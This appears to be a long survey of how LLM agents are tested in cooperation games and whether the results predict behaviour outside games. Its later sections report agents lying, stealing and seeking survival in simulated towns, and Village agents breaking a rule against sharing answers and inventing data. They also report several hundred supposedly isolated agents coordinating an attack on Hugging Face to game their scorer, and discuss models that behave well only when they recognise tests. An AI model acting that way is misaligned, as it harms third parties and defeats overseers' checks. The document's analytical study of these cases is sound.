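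Asking the model again avoids much of the problem. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) give a model three attempts to give a valid move before they record a defection. They also cap defections recorded this way at 2% of the moves in any batch, so the rule can lower a batch's cooperation rate by at most 2 percentage points.

Fake moves also distort the results of the models that did answer. In the bluffing game, wins over models that weren't really playing raised the other models' ratings by 43 to 176 points. The first version reported that models with high ratings in that game had low ratings in a game about predicting a partner's confidence, with a correlation of −0.95. Only four models had enough valid moves in both games, and the correlation across those four is −0.36, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.96 to 0.85.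 Pechon-Elkins and Chun have withdrawn the claim.

### Two errors that agreed with each other

In the bluffing game, each player gets a secret number from 1 to 6, claims a number at least that high, and can challenge the other's claim. The higher claim earns 3 points. A player who catches a bluff gains 4 points and the bluffer loses 4, while a player who challenges an honest claim loses 2 and the other player gains 2.

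The first version compared the models with an equilibrium from a formula whose payoffs differed from the program's. In that equilibrium, players bluff 34.0% of the time when their number is 3 or lower. In the equilibrium Pechon-Elkins and Chun have now calculated for the actual game, players with a 1 or 2 always bluff and everyone else is honest, so the rate for numbers up to 3 is two thirds.

If a claim is a bluff with probability p, a challenge earns 4p − 2(1 − p) on average, which is zero when p is one third. In the equilibrium, a player with a 1 claims 6 half the time and a player with a 6 always claims 6, so one in three claims of 6 is a bluff. A challenger then neither gains nor loses on average.

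The models bluffed in 277 of 538 real answers (51.5%) with low numbers in the last two rounds, but the log showed a rate of 34.4%. The parser had turned empty replies into claims of 1, which can never be bluffs, and the program divided by 806, which included those replies. Two unrelated errors had made the data match the theory almost perfectly, and the first version reported that the models had converged to within 4% of the equilibrium.

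A third error reversed a result about wording. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 played copies of themselves with three descriptions of the bluffing game, ten matches each. The first version reported that bluffing disappeared with the two new descriptions. But the logs of those games lacked a field that the analysis program used, and the program reported "no data" as a bluff rate of 0. The correct rates for low numbers are:

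| Model | Original story | Formal description | Payoffs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 67% | 65% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59% | 59% | 58% |

Unlike the original prompt, the new ones omit the word "bluff" and show the range of allowed claims in every round. GPT-4o-mini may avoid an action labeled as bluffing, or it may overlook the option unless the prompt shows which claims are allowed. Separating these explanations would require changing one feature at a time.

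### The size of the payoffs and the language

Multiplying all of a game's payoffs by the same positive number doesn't change its best moves or equilibria, so the cooperation rate should stay the same. Han and colleagues tested this in 10,000 ten-round Prisoner's Dilemmas. Five models played copies of themselves, with the payoffs in each game multiplied by one of ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000.

| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest cooperation rate |
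|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

Grok was the least cooperative of the five models at one payoff size and the most cooperative at another, so a study that tested only one payoff size could have ranked it first or last.

Chance alone would produce some gap between the highest and lowest rate, even if payoff size had no effect. Han and colleagues therefore shuffled the payoff-size labels among the matches 2,000 times for each model, and the shuffled data almost never produced a gap as large as the real one. The models' rates moved in different directions as payoff size changed, so the average over all five models varied by only 15 percentage points. Researchers should test several payoff sizes and report the results for each model separately.

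Each agent's prompt also described it as either cooperative or selfish. At the two smallest payoff sizes, all five models cooperated more when described as selfish, and Qwen and Grok did so at every size. The models may have mistaken penalties for rewards. The numbers are those of Huynh and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, multiplied by the payoff size, and the prompt labels them as penalties, which makes B the cooperative choice. A model that read them as rewards would choose A to be cooperative and B to be selfish, so its choices would be logged as the opposite of what the prompt asked for.

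Han and colleagues checked that the program assigned the penalties correctly, but point out that this doesn't show whether the models understood the game. An experimenter could test their understanding by asking each model, in a separate conversation, what both players get in each of the four cases and whether a high number is good or bad.

The prompts were in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. For every model, payoff size mattered about twice as much in some languages as in others. But the Arabic and Chinese prompts describe penalties and then tell the agent to maximise its reward, so the differences may come from the translation rather than the language. Translating each prompt back into English before the experiment would reveal such errors.

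### Suggested moves

A default number in the prompt can change a model's choice. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, had seven models decide how many tokens, from 0 to 30, to take from a resource shared by four players. The group does best if each player takes 11.5 tokens, while a selfish player in equilibrium takes about 18. The researchers measured how much more likely a model was to choose a number when the prompt gave it as the default than when there was no default.

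One of the defaults was 26, which makes sense for neither the group nor a selfish player. GPT-5.4 chose it with a probability of 27% when the prompt called it pre-selected and said the model could change it. The probability was 88% when the prompt called it pre-filled and said the model could keep it or choose another number. Averaged over all models and defaults, the probability of choosing the default rose by 42 percentage points with the most permissive wording and by 70 with the two strongest wordings.

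Montero-Porras and colleagues' results for the default of 26 don't fully support their conclusion that wording matters more than which model is playing. With all four wordings, GPT-5.1 chose 26 at least 92% of the time and Llama 3.3 chose it at most 1% of the time. The models also had to answer without reasoning first, so the effect of wording may differ in models that think before they choose.

Experimenters can accidentally suggest a move, for instance by using the letter A in a sample reply that shows the required format. The simplest remedy is to leave out the sample or change its letter from match to match. Defaults influenced the models less when they could choose only 0, 15 or 30, so games with two moves may be less vulnerable.

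### Games and tests that models recognise

A model may repeat the standard answer to the prisoner's dilemma from its training data without examining the payoffs, because textbooks and articles have discussed the game for decades. Affonso still uses the payoffs that Axelrod used in 1980 (5, 3, 1 and 0), and so do Pechon-Elkins and Chun. Something similar seems to happen with puzzles about what other people believe. Pechon-Elkins and Chun cite work by Tomer Ullman in which models failed after small changes to familiar puzzles.

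New names and neutral labels make a game harder to recognise. A more direct test keeps the familiar story but changes the payoffs so that the textbook answer is wrong. Suppose two suspects get 4 points each if both stay silent and 1 each if both confess. If only one confesses, that player gets 3 and the other gets 2. Each player now does better by staying silent, whether the partner stays silent (4 instead of 3) or confesses (2 instead of 1). A model that still confesses is probably following the familiar story and ignoring the payoffs.

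A model may also recognise that it is being tested. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of why this matters. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has harmful goals, and that such a model would misbehave in 1% of tasks. A harmful model would then have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing 1,000 tests (0.99 to the power of 1,000), so a clean record would be very reassuring. But if a harmful model would recognise the tests and behave well in all of them, the chance that the model is harmful would still be 50% after 1,000 clean tests.

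Models may behave differently in a coordination game if they suspect it is a test, but this is an argument rather than a measured effect. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) looked for signs of test awareness in eight tasks, including customer service and programming but no cooperation games. The models very rarely wrote that they might be in a test. The true rate of awareness could be much higher, because a model can notice a test without mentioning it, and the researchers could see only part of the models' reasoning.

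Most coordination games are obviously experiments, since they present a table of points for two arbitrary letters. Montero-Porras and colleagues even told their models that they were taking part in one. Models might act differently if they thought the consequences were real, and playing more matches can't show whether they would. Researchers can test this by comparing the game with a realistic version of the same dilemma, or by telling half of the agents that their choices will affect real users, though the agents may not believe it.

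### Why ten rounds are not ten observations

Treating rounds from the same match as independent can make a cooperation rate look more precise than it is. Suppose a model plays ten matches of ten rounds each, cooperating in every round of six matches and defecting in every round of the other four. Its cooperation rate is 60%. Because the first move of each match predicts the other nine, there are only ten independent observations, not 100. The standard error is therefore √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 10), or 15.5 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 90%. Treating all 100 moves as independent would give a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100), or 4.9 points, and an interval from about 50% to 70%.

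Suppose two models each play ten matches of ten moves. One cooperates throughout six matches and defects throughout four, and the other cooperates throughout four and defects throughout six. If you count 100 independent moves per model, the difference between 60% and 40% looks highly significant, with a p-value of about 0.005. But if both models had the same 50% chance of cooperating throughout any match, their cooperation rates would differ by 20 percentage points or more about half the time.

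Moves in the same match are usually correlated, though not perfectly. If any two moves in a match have a correlation of ρ, and each match has m moves, the variance of the average over all moves is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if the moves were independent. With ten moves per match and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 5.5, so 100 moves give about as much information as 18 independent ones. The two players' moves are also related, because each player responds to the other.

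Han and colleagues deal with this by resampling whole matches. They draw matches at random from the log, allowing repeats, until they have as many as in the original, and calculate the cooperation rate. They do this 1,500 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Pechon-Elkins and Chun do the same for some of their estimates, but not for the cooperation rate of 89.5% in the last five rounds. They give that rate a standard error of 0.5 points, calculated as if all 3,397 moves were independent. If the ten moves in each match's last five rounds were all identical, it would be about 1.7 points.

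Resampling can't make up for too few matches. Huynh and colleagues ran each version of their three-player public goods game ten times, which gives 300 decisions but only ten independent groups. In the bluffing game, Claude Haiku's overall bluff rate was nearly the same with all three descriptions, but its last-round rates were 22%, 40% and 70%, each based on only nine or ten moves.

### Models that disappear

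By the time the corrected audit came out, OpenAI had retired GPT-4o-mini and Google had scheduled Gemini 2.0 Flash to shut down in March 2026, a month after the games, so nobody can repeat the experiment with the same seven models. Huynh and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large in 2025, and the follow-up by Han and colleagues used none of them, so any disagreement between the two studies could come from the models or from the changes to the experiment.

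A newer version of a model can behave differently from the old one, so it is not a reliable substitute. Kimi K2.5 gave no empty replies in the bluffing game, although its predecessor rarely answered. Including at least one model with downloadable weights helps, because researchers can keep a copy and run it again years later.

Saved transcripts also let researchers correct results after a model is no longer available. Pechon-Elkins and Chun could recover GPT-4o-mini's real bluff rates because they had kept its raw replies.

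### What to check in a paper

| Check | What a careful paper reports | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Validity mask | Share of valid moves for each model and game, and what the program did with the others | Only overall averages, with no mention of failed replies |
| Comprehension test | Answers to separate questions about the payoffs and the goal | Checks only that replies had the right format |
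| Reworded and relabelled versions | Results for each wording, order of labels and payoff size | One prompt, or an average that hides the differences |
| Released transcripts | Full prompts and raw replies | Only the moves that the program extracted |
| Exact model versions | Full version names, dates, temperature and token limit | Only a product name, such as "Gemini" |

If a paper lacks a validity mask or treats rounds as independent, readers can correct this using complete transcripts. A missing comprehension test is harder to fix, because someone has to ask the model the questions while it is still available.

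## Does behaviour in a game predict behaviour elsewhere?

Suppose an experiment has none of the faults described above and finds that a model cooperates in 70% of its moves. That number describes one game with one set of prompts. Most readers want to know something else, such as whether the model will share a computing budget with other agents at work. The degree to which a result holds outside the experiment that produced it is its external validity. For a cooperation score, it covers three separate claims:

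- The model behaves the same way if the payoffs stay the same but the story changes. One model and two wordings are enough to test this.
- The model behaves similarly in a different game. To show that a cooperative model is cooperative in general, researchers need several games and many models.
- The model behaves similarly when nobody has set up a game. Researchers have to observe it at work and decide for themselves what counts as cooperation.

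A model could pass the test of rewording and still fail the other two.

### What happened when people left the laboratory

Economists have asked the same question about people for much longer. In 2007, Steven Levitt and John List gave reasons why generosity in a laboratory might not carry over to ordinary life. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, summarise them: experimenters are watching, the choices are rarely anonymous, the context matters and nobody can fully control it, the stakes are different, the participants differ from the people of interest, and the experiment limits the options and the time.

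Most of these problems apply to AI agents too. A model may recognise that it is being tested, the points it plays for are worth nothing, and it often has only two moves to choose from. Unrepresentative participants are less of a problem, because the model that plays the game can be the same one that later does the work, although usually with different instructions and tools.

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez tested whether behaviour in games predicts behaviour elsewhere. Their participants came to a laboratory on three days of one week. On the first day, they reported how often they had done things like giving to charity or carrying a stranger's belongings. On the second, they played seven one-shot games for money, including a trust game and a public goods game. On the third, they did an unrelated task, and on the way out each met one of five staged situations in which they could give money or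 help somebody. Participants' choices in the games explained hardly any of their behaviour in the staged situations or their reported past behaviour.

The journal version, *On the external validity of social preference games* (2019), adds a review of earlier studies. Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023), in *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*, report that only 39.7% of the correlations in those studies were statistically significant and that the average correlation was 0.14. A correlation of 0.14 is nearly useless for judging individuals. If both measures follow a bell curve, someone who is more generous than the median in the game has about a 54% chance of being above the median outside it.

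The true link could be weaker than this, because journals are more likely to publish positive results, which raises the average. It could also be stronger, because most of these studies compare one or two decisions in a game with a single act outside it, and the noise in single acts lowers the average.

Wang and Navarro-Martinez improved the prediction by making the game more like the situation it was meant to predict. Students first played versions of the dictator game, in which one player decides how to split some money. They were then paid €15 in notes and small coins and sent through a square where a woman was collecting for a charity. In the plainest version of the game, the recipient was an anonymous student. Other versions added a recipient in real need, money that the player had earned, and a face-to-face request. The more of these features a game had, the better it predicted donations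 in the square. But the added features didn't help predict who would follow a link about volunteering in an email some weeks later, so they made the game a better model of the charity collection without making it a better measure of generosity in general.

Defenders of laboratory games reasonably reply that economists built them to test theories, not to predict what individuals will do. An experiment can show that people contribute more when they can punish free-riders, and this may be just as true in a fishing village, even if you can't predict from the game which villager will take too many fish.

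This reply applies to some AI experiments, such as Tewolde and colleagues' test of whether contracts increase cooperation, because they measure the effect of a rule. It doesn't apply when a company picks a model for a team of agents because the model cooperated 71.5% of the time, since the company is using the score to predict that particular model's behaviour.

### The same payoffs in another story

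*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) retells six simple games as stories about AI risks. The risks come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which lists about 1,600. GPT-5.1 picked out 604 that involve several parties with their own interests, matched them to the games and wrote a story for each match. After filtering, 1,535 stories remained, including 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas and 317 stag hunts.

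In one of the Prisoner's Dilemmas, a defence minister has to decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, while a rival country makes the same choice. If both limit them, they stay roughly equal and avoid an arms race. The minister does best by speeding up while the rival limits, and worst in the reverse case. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up and Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit.

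On average, fifteen models cooperated in 47% of the Prisoner's Dilemma stories, with rates from 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98% for Claude Opus 4.5. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to the stories, the share of choices that were best for both players together fell by 10.6 percentage points in games where self-interest and the common good conflict. The drop was 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 models and a few others, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o hardly changed. When the prompt contained only the payoffs, the models defected about 91% of the time.

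This fits the earlier evidence from tables of points. GPT-5 Nano cooperated in 1.5% of its moves in Affonso's games but in 49% of these Prisoner's Dilemma stories. Llama 3.3 70B often defected in Affonso's games even after its partner had cooperated, but it cooperated in 84% of the stories. The number of rounds and the instructions also differed, so the story may not explain all of the gap.

A model that cooperates in the stories and defects in the tables may still be consistent. The payoffs cover only the two players, but the stories also mention accidents, frightened citizens and moral costs. An agent that cares about bystanders therefore has a reason to limit autonomous weapons in the stories, but not when the prompt contains only four pairs of numbers. Researchers could test whether wording alone explains the difference by writing stories with the same payoffs and no bystanders, such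 as one about two shops choosing their opening hours.

Each story is told in the first person, so it also reads like a person asking for advice. A model that recommends restraint to a minister may be acting as a responsible adviser would, and it may behave differently when it is competing for something itself.

Even the names of the moves can change what a choice means. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) includes two prompts for the same repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with identical points. One calls the moves "Cooperate" and "Defect", while the other calls them cooperating fairly and exploiting the other person for personal gain. Only the second prompt describes defecting as wronging someone.

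People also respond to how a game is framed. According to Montero-Porras and colleagues, Engel, Großmann and Ockenfels (2025) found that framing can have strong effects in Prisoner's Dilemmas played only by machines, similar to those in human experiments. A cooperation rate is therefore incomplete without a description of the framing.

Some findings hold when the same game is presented with a different story. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained simple statistical models to read a language model's inferences about its opponents from its internal activity. In four of five tests, these readings were more accurate than the language model's own answers. The result held when they presented a table of payoffs as a financial decision, and a party game about a hidden impostor as a hunt for a corporate spy.

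That result is about what models know, not whether they cooperate. Sobotka and colleagues also found that the models often failed to act on what they knew. In about 95% of games, the models would have earned more by choosing the best action for the beliefs the researchers decoded. So a model could understand its partner equally well in two stories and still treat the partner differently in each.

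### From one game to another

Cobben and colleagues' data also show whether a model that cooperates in one game cooperates in others. Besides the Prisoner's Dilemma and the stag hunt, they used Chicken, named after a contest in which two drivers race towards each other. Each wants to go straight while the other swerves, but if neither swerves, both get the worst outcome. The table gives the share of choices that were best for the two players together.

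| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 84% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 91% |
| Qwen3 8B | 27% | 85% | 36% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% | 91% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% | 54% |

Unusually, GPT-5.2 cooperated more often in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperating always lowers the player's own payoff, than in the stag hunt, where it can be the best move even for a selfish player. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated more often in the stag hunt, as game theory would suggest.

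Across all 15 models, scores in the Prisoner's Dilemma have a correlation of about 0.54 with scores in the stag hunt and 0.49 with scores in Chicken, but the correlation between the stag hunt and Chicken is only 0.06. These figures suggest that no single trait of cooperativeness lies behind all three games. But with 15 models they are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.49 runs from about −0.03 to 0.80, even treating the four GPT-5 models as unrelated.

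### From games to work

*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) is the nearest thing to a test outside games. In it, 41 open-weight models played six games in groups and then worked on science reports. Four teams of two or three agents prepared the data, built a statistical model, evaluated it and wrote the report. The teams shared a budget of between $0.50 and $10, and the project failed if the money ran out too early. GPT-5.4 mini then rated each report's accuracy, quality and completeness.

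The table shows how the ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed for models that scored one standard deviation higher on a game. It leaves out the game most like the collective-risk dilemma, where the differences were tiny.

| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| More effort, where the lowest effort sets the reward | +0.02 | −0.04 | −0.10 |
| More tokens given to the group | −0.05 | +0.15 | −0.27 |
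| More taken from a shared resource | −0.07 | +0.65 | +0.04 |
| More taken when others can punish it | +0.02 | −0.52 | +0.31 |
| More withdrawn for a joint project | −0.02 | −0.16 | −0.23 |

If cooperative models worked better together, the numbers in the first two rows would be positive and those in the next two negative. Only four of the twelve have the expected sign. The two largest, +0.65 and −0.52, come from two versions of nearly the same game. When two measures overlap this much, a statistical model can give one a large positive weight and the other a large negative weight, so neither weight means much by itself.

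Kumar and colleagues rely most on the last row, where every value is negative. They interpret a large withdrawal as taking too much from a common pool. But players lose a point for each unit they withdraw, and each unit raises the quality of their own work, on which the whole project depends. If everyone withdraws nothing, the project fails. The group does best when each player withdraws 6 of a possible 10 units. Raising a withdrawal from 2 to 6 is therefore more cooperative, while raising it from 6 to 10 is wasteful, and an average withdrawal combines both kinds of change.

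The confidence intervals are also too narrow. The analysis uses 3,473 reports, about 85 per model, but each model has only one score per game. The calculation includes no term for other differences between models, so it treats 85 reports from one model almost like reports from 85 models. If the residuals for two reports from the same model have a correlation of just 0.2, the intervals for the game scores should be about four times as wide.

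Kumar and colleagues claim only a predictive association, and they control for general ability with three standard tests. If their games do predict behaviour elsewhere, they would be convenient, since one round of all six takes 1.5 minutes and a single report takes about ten minutes.

However, the outcome measured is the quality of a report, not the conduct of the agents. A report may be poor because a model writes bad code, even if it treats the other agents generously. The same setup could measure conduct, for instance by recording how much of the budget the early teams leave for the later ones, or how often one team makes another redo work that uses a lot of the budget. No published study seems to have compared models' scores in games with measures like these.

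### How many models would it take?

Suppose researchers wanted to run that study and expected a correlation of r between game scores and conduct. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent models they need is approximately

n = 3 + (2.80 ÷ z)², where z = ½ ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)).

The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance level, and 0.84, for the 80% chance. If r is 0.14, as in the human studies, z is 0.141 and n is about 398. Solving the formula for r shows what smaller studies can detect:

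| Independent models | Smallest correlation they can reliably detect |
|---|---|
| 7 (as in Pechon-Elkins and Chun) | 0.89 |
| 15 (Cobben and colleagues) | 0.67 |
| 25 (Affonso) | 0.54 |
| 41 (Kumar and colleagues) | 0.43 |
| 398 | 0.14 |

The models also need to be independent, and 400 unrelated language models probably don't exist. The 41 models in the science study come from 12 families, and versions of Qwen or Gemma share much of their training. If scores for two models from the same family had a correlation of 0.7 on both the game and the work, the 41 models would provide about as much information as 19 unrelated ones.

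On the other hand, 0.14 may be too low for models, because researchers can measure them far more precisely than they can measure people. Noise shrinks the measured correlation to the true one multiplied by √(a × b), where a and b are the reliabilities of the two measures (the share of the variation in each that isn't noise). If both reliabilities were 0.4 in the human studies, a measured correlation of 0.14 would correspond to a true one of 0.35. With models, researchers can repeat the game and the task until the noise nearly disappears. They would then need only about 62 models to detect a correlation of 0.35, though that is still more than any of the studies above had.

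### Changing one thing in both places

Researchers can avoid the shortage of models by changing one feature in both the game and the work, then checking whether the change has the same effect on the same model in both settings. This replaces the question of whether cooperative models stay cooperative. The precision then depends on the number of runs, which researchers can increase.

For example, two agents have separate programming jobs, and each has a spare hour of computing time. An agent can keep the hour to improve its own result a little, or hand it over to improve its partner's result by twice as much. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the matching game has payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The experimenter varies the partner's record by scripting the partner to either hand over or keep its spare hour on the previous job.

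| | Partner shared last time | Partner kept the hour last time |
|---|---|---|
| Game with points | 200 runs | 200 runs |
| Programming job | 200 runs | 200 runs |

With 800 runs per model, researchers have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 20 percentage points between the two effects. Suppose cooperation in the game falls from 90% to 10% after the partner kept its hour, while sharing on the job falls from 80% to 60%. The model reciprocates in both the game and the job, but the effect on the job is a quarter of the size. A developer who relied on the game would greatly overestimate how well retaliation protects against agents that don't share.

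The science study comes close to this design in one respect, because Kumar and colleagues tested the same prompt in both the games and the science work. The prompt asked agents to think about what the others know and want. In the games, it moved play slightly closer to the best outcome for the group. In the science work, it made reports slightly more complete but had no detectable effect on their accuracy or quality. The researchers measured cooperation only in the games and assessed the finished reports in the science work, so the comparison doesn't show whether the prompt made the agents more cooperative when doing science.

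The feature also has to be the same in both places, not just have the same name. In Tewolde and colleagues' games, contracts raised average welfare even more than mediation did. When Cobben and colleagues added contracts to their stories, the share of choices that were best for both players rose by only 3 percentage points, compared with 31 for a mediator. But Tewolde and colleagues' agents wrote their own contracts, with payments that changed the points, whereas Cobben and colleagues added a paragraph that described a binding agreement. The results therefore don't show that contracts work in games but not in realistic situations. The mediator in Cobben and colleagues' stories gave each player private advice and didn't play on anyone's behalf.

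The type of game also mattered, which an average over six games does not show. In Chicken, contracts increased how often neither side gave way, from 6% of games to 38%, because models often went straight after learning that the other side would swerve.

If an effect differs between the game and the job, researchers can look for where it changes by moving from one to the other in steps, as Wang and Navarro-Martinez did with the dictator game. They could start with a table of points, then present the same choice as a story about computing time, then let the agent make it with real software tools, and finally place it among the other decisions of a long job. If sharing after a bad experience stays at 10% until the last step and then jumps to 60%, the agent may not have noticed what its partner did in the long job.

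In their experiment, the added features helped to predict donations but not interest in volunteering, so testing one job isn't enough. A transfer study should include a second job that the researchers didn't have in mind when they designed the game, such as one in which an agent can warn its partner about an error but doing so sets back its own work.

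## What have AI agents done when no game was set for them?

In open-ended interaction, no experimenter has set the possible moves, the payoffs or when the interaction ends, so observers have to work out afterwards what the agents could have done, who gained and who lost. A useful question for each case below is whether a game experiment could have predicted what happened.

### Simulated towns

Emergence AI, a startup that helps small businesses build AI applications, runs simulated towns whose residents are language models. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) argue that most tests give an agent one task and score it within hours, whereas agents at work may run for weeks or months.

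The company's post *EMERGENCE WORLD* describes the first run, which had five towns of ten agents each. The agents had roles such as engineer or conflict mediator, and the rules banned theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding. The towns differed only in the underlying model. Angelo (2026) reports in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest* that Claude's town was the safest, while Grok's agents committed about 180 crimes and died out within four days.

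Whether a game could have predicted this depends on the game. In Cobben and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma stories, Claude Opus 4.5 almost always cooperated and Grok 4.1 Fast almost never did, which fits the outcome. But Grok 4.20 was the most generous model in the collective-risk dilemma, and in Han and colleagues' games it could come first or last depending on the size of the payoffs. Because almost any outcome can be matched to some game in hindsight, researchers would have to choose the game before the town starts to make a real prediction.

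One town per model also gives little basis for prediction. The ten residents respond to each other, so a town is closer to one observation than to ten. If every model had the same 20% chance of ending up with a collapsed town, at least one of five towns would still collapse 67% of the time, and the model running it would look dangerous. Akkil and colleagues also report that the same model behaved differently in a mixed population, so even a reliable result for ten copies of a model might not hold when it interacts with other models.

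Emergence World 2 began on 29 June 2026 and ran for 16 days in seven towns, each with one model, according to HuffPost's *Πείραμα με AI agents* (2026). This time the company staged shocks, including phishing attacks and misinformation campaigns. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) reports the company's findings that agents gave in to social pressure, accepted false information from each other without checking it, and developed a language that human observers found hard to follow. The company also found that agents looked for ways to survive when they believed humans might end the experiment.

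These are a company's claims about its own product, and the design makes them hard to interpret. Each model had only one town, so there was no town without shocks to compare it with, and a change after a shock may simply have come with time. The vote to "kill" an agent is also hard to interpret, because Barkley doesn't say whether the simulation offered removal as an action or the agents came up with it themselves. If the simulation offered it, the vote resembles those in *Agent Island*, where players have to eliminate somebody every round. If the agents came up with it, no payoff table would have included it.

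A game could have tested the failure to check information, as Chen's locked-room experiment did. But Chen's agents saw checking on their list of moves in every round, which reminds an agent that its partner might be wrong, whereas agents living in a town have to think of checking themselves.

### Contestants that help each other

The AI Village, a public experiment run by the British non-profit Sage, uses real computers and the real internet. Each agent has its own computer, and all of them share a group chat. From April to December 2025, 19 models worked on 16 goals, according to Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*

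Some of the agents' goals were contests. In January 2026, they competed to solve the most exercises on a security training website, and the organiser told them to work independently and not to share answers. According to AI Digest's *Hack the OWASP Juice Shop hacking playground*, they shared answers anyway, and by the last few minutes they were posting exact solutions for their rivals. A language model wrote that summary, but Sage's director, Adam Binksmith, also says in Hindustan Times' *Bot on earth?* that agents in head-to-head contests often share answers and help each other.

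In an earlier contest, in the summer of 2025, agents competed to run the most profitable online shop. They kept passing on technical fixes to their competitors, according to the summary in AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*. But one of them, o3, published an article exposing a discount that Claude Opus 4 had made up. This summary, also written by a model, needs some caution. According to it, Gemini never managed to list a product, but the organisers' final count on AI Digest gives Gemini four orders and a profit of $22.

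A player who cared only about winning wouldn't help a rival, because that lowers its own chance of coming first. But the agents weren't necessarily being generous, since winning brought them nothing and their developers had trained them to help whoever asks. They also remembered working together on earlier goals. Tekofsky points out that there is only one copy of each model in the Village, with one set of memories, so nobody can tell a model's general habits from the habits that its one copy picked up there. In Madmoun and Lahlou's experiment, lessons from earlier games also carried over into a game where they didn't fit.

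In a contest to play as many video games as possible, agents announced which games they were doing well in, and others switched to those games and scored more than they would have alone. When the Village team reran the contest a few times without a shared chat, the agents stayed with the first game they found. This comparison is close to an experiment and suggests that the chat caused the copying, but there were too few reruns to tell how large the effect is.

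Researchers could also study answer sharing in a game by giving each contestant some answers and access to a chat, and forbidding sharing in half of the matches. Few would think of this design, because theory predicts that contestants won't send helpful messages when only one can win. A standard cooperation rate would also be misleading, since it would give the highest scores to agents that broke the organiser's rule against sharing.

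### Misplaced trust

The Village's agents also wasted time because they trusted each other. When o3 invented a contact list of 93 people, the other agents believed it existed, and the group lost more than eight hours.

Agents also made mistakes when they were suspicious of each other. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes the Village as a field site, not a controlled experiment, but one project there included a game. The agents were building a role-playing game together, and each secretly rolled a die every day. Any agent that rolled a one was a saboteur and had to hide a reference to an egg in the code. DeepSeek mistook GPT-5's uneven indentation for a secret message about an egg, and the group voted GPT-5 out.

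The die gave each agent a one-in-six chance of being a saboteur, so we can calculate how suspicious the agents should have been. Suppose saboteurs produce odd-looking code 60% of the time and honest agents 30% of the time. If an agent's code looks odd, the chance that it is a saboteur rises only to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.25), or about 29%, so the agent is still probably honest.

On another occasion, Claude Sonnet 4.5 admitted in the public chat that it was a saboteur, then denied having admitted it. Another agent produced the timestamped log, but the group began to doubt it, and the agent that had first noticed the admission apologised for spreading unverified information. One could have predicted poor detective work from *LieCraft* and Secret Mafia. It would have been harder to predict from them that a confident denial could outweigh a written record, because in most such games nobody can look up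 what a player really did.

### Seven hundred agents with a common project

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of computer-security skills. Each agent had its own task, and OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from each other. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research later investigated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents made contact and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

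The agents had a common interest in getting a passing score, even though many had tasks that were impossible by mistake. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. One agent handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and agents that received assignments often passed parts of them on. The agents agreed on words for claiming or stopping a job, but still sometimes interfered with each other's work.

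The share of agents that took part depends heavily on which agents you count. About 58% of the 1,200 that made contact took part, as did over 90% of the 533 that had been in contact for at least four hours when the attack began. But if OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, less than 4% of the total took part. The agents in contact weren't a random sample, because many had come into contact by looking for ways to cheat.

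Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempt but would give the others useful information. These agents may have given up very little. Recruiters looked for agents that had almost used up their budget, and one told a candidate that it had no score left to lose, that its experiment would save hundreds of others, and that it should keep its commitment. Suppose an agent believes that it has a 2% chance of passing and that its experiment would raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. By running the experiment, the agent gives up 0.02 expected passes and creates 3. Contributing to a public good with a high multiplication factor is similar, because the contributor gives up little compared with what the group gains.

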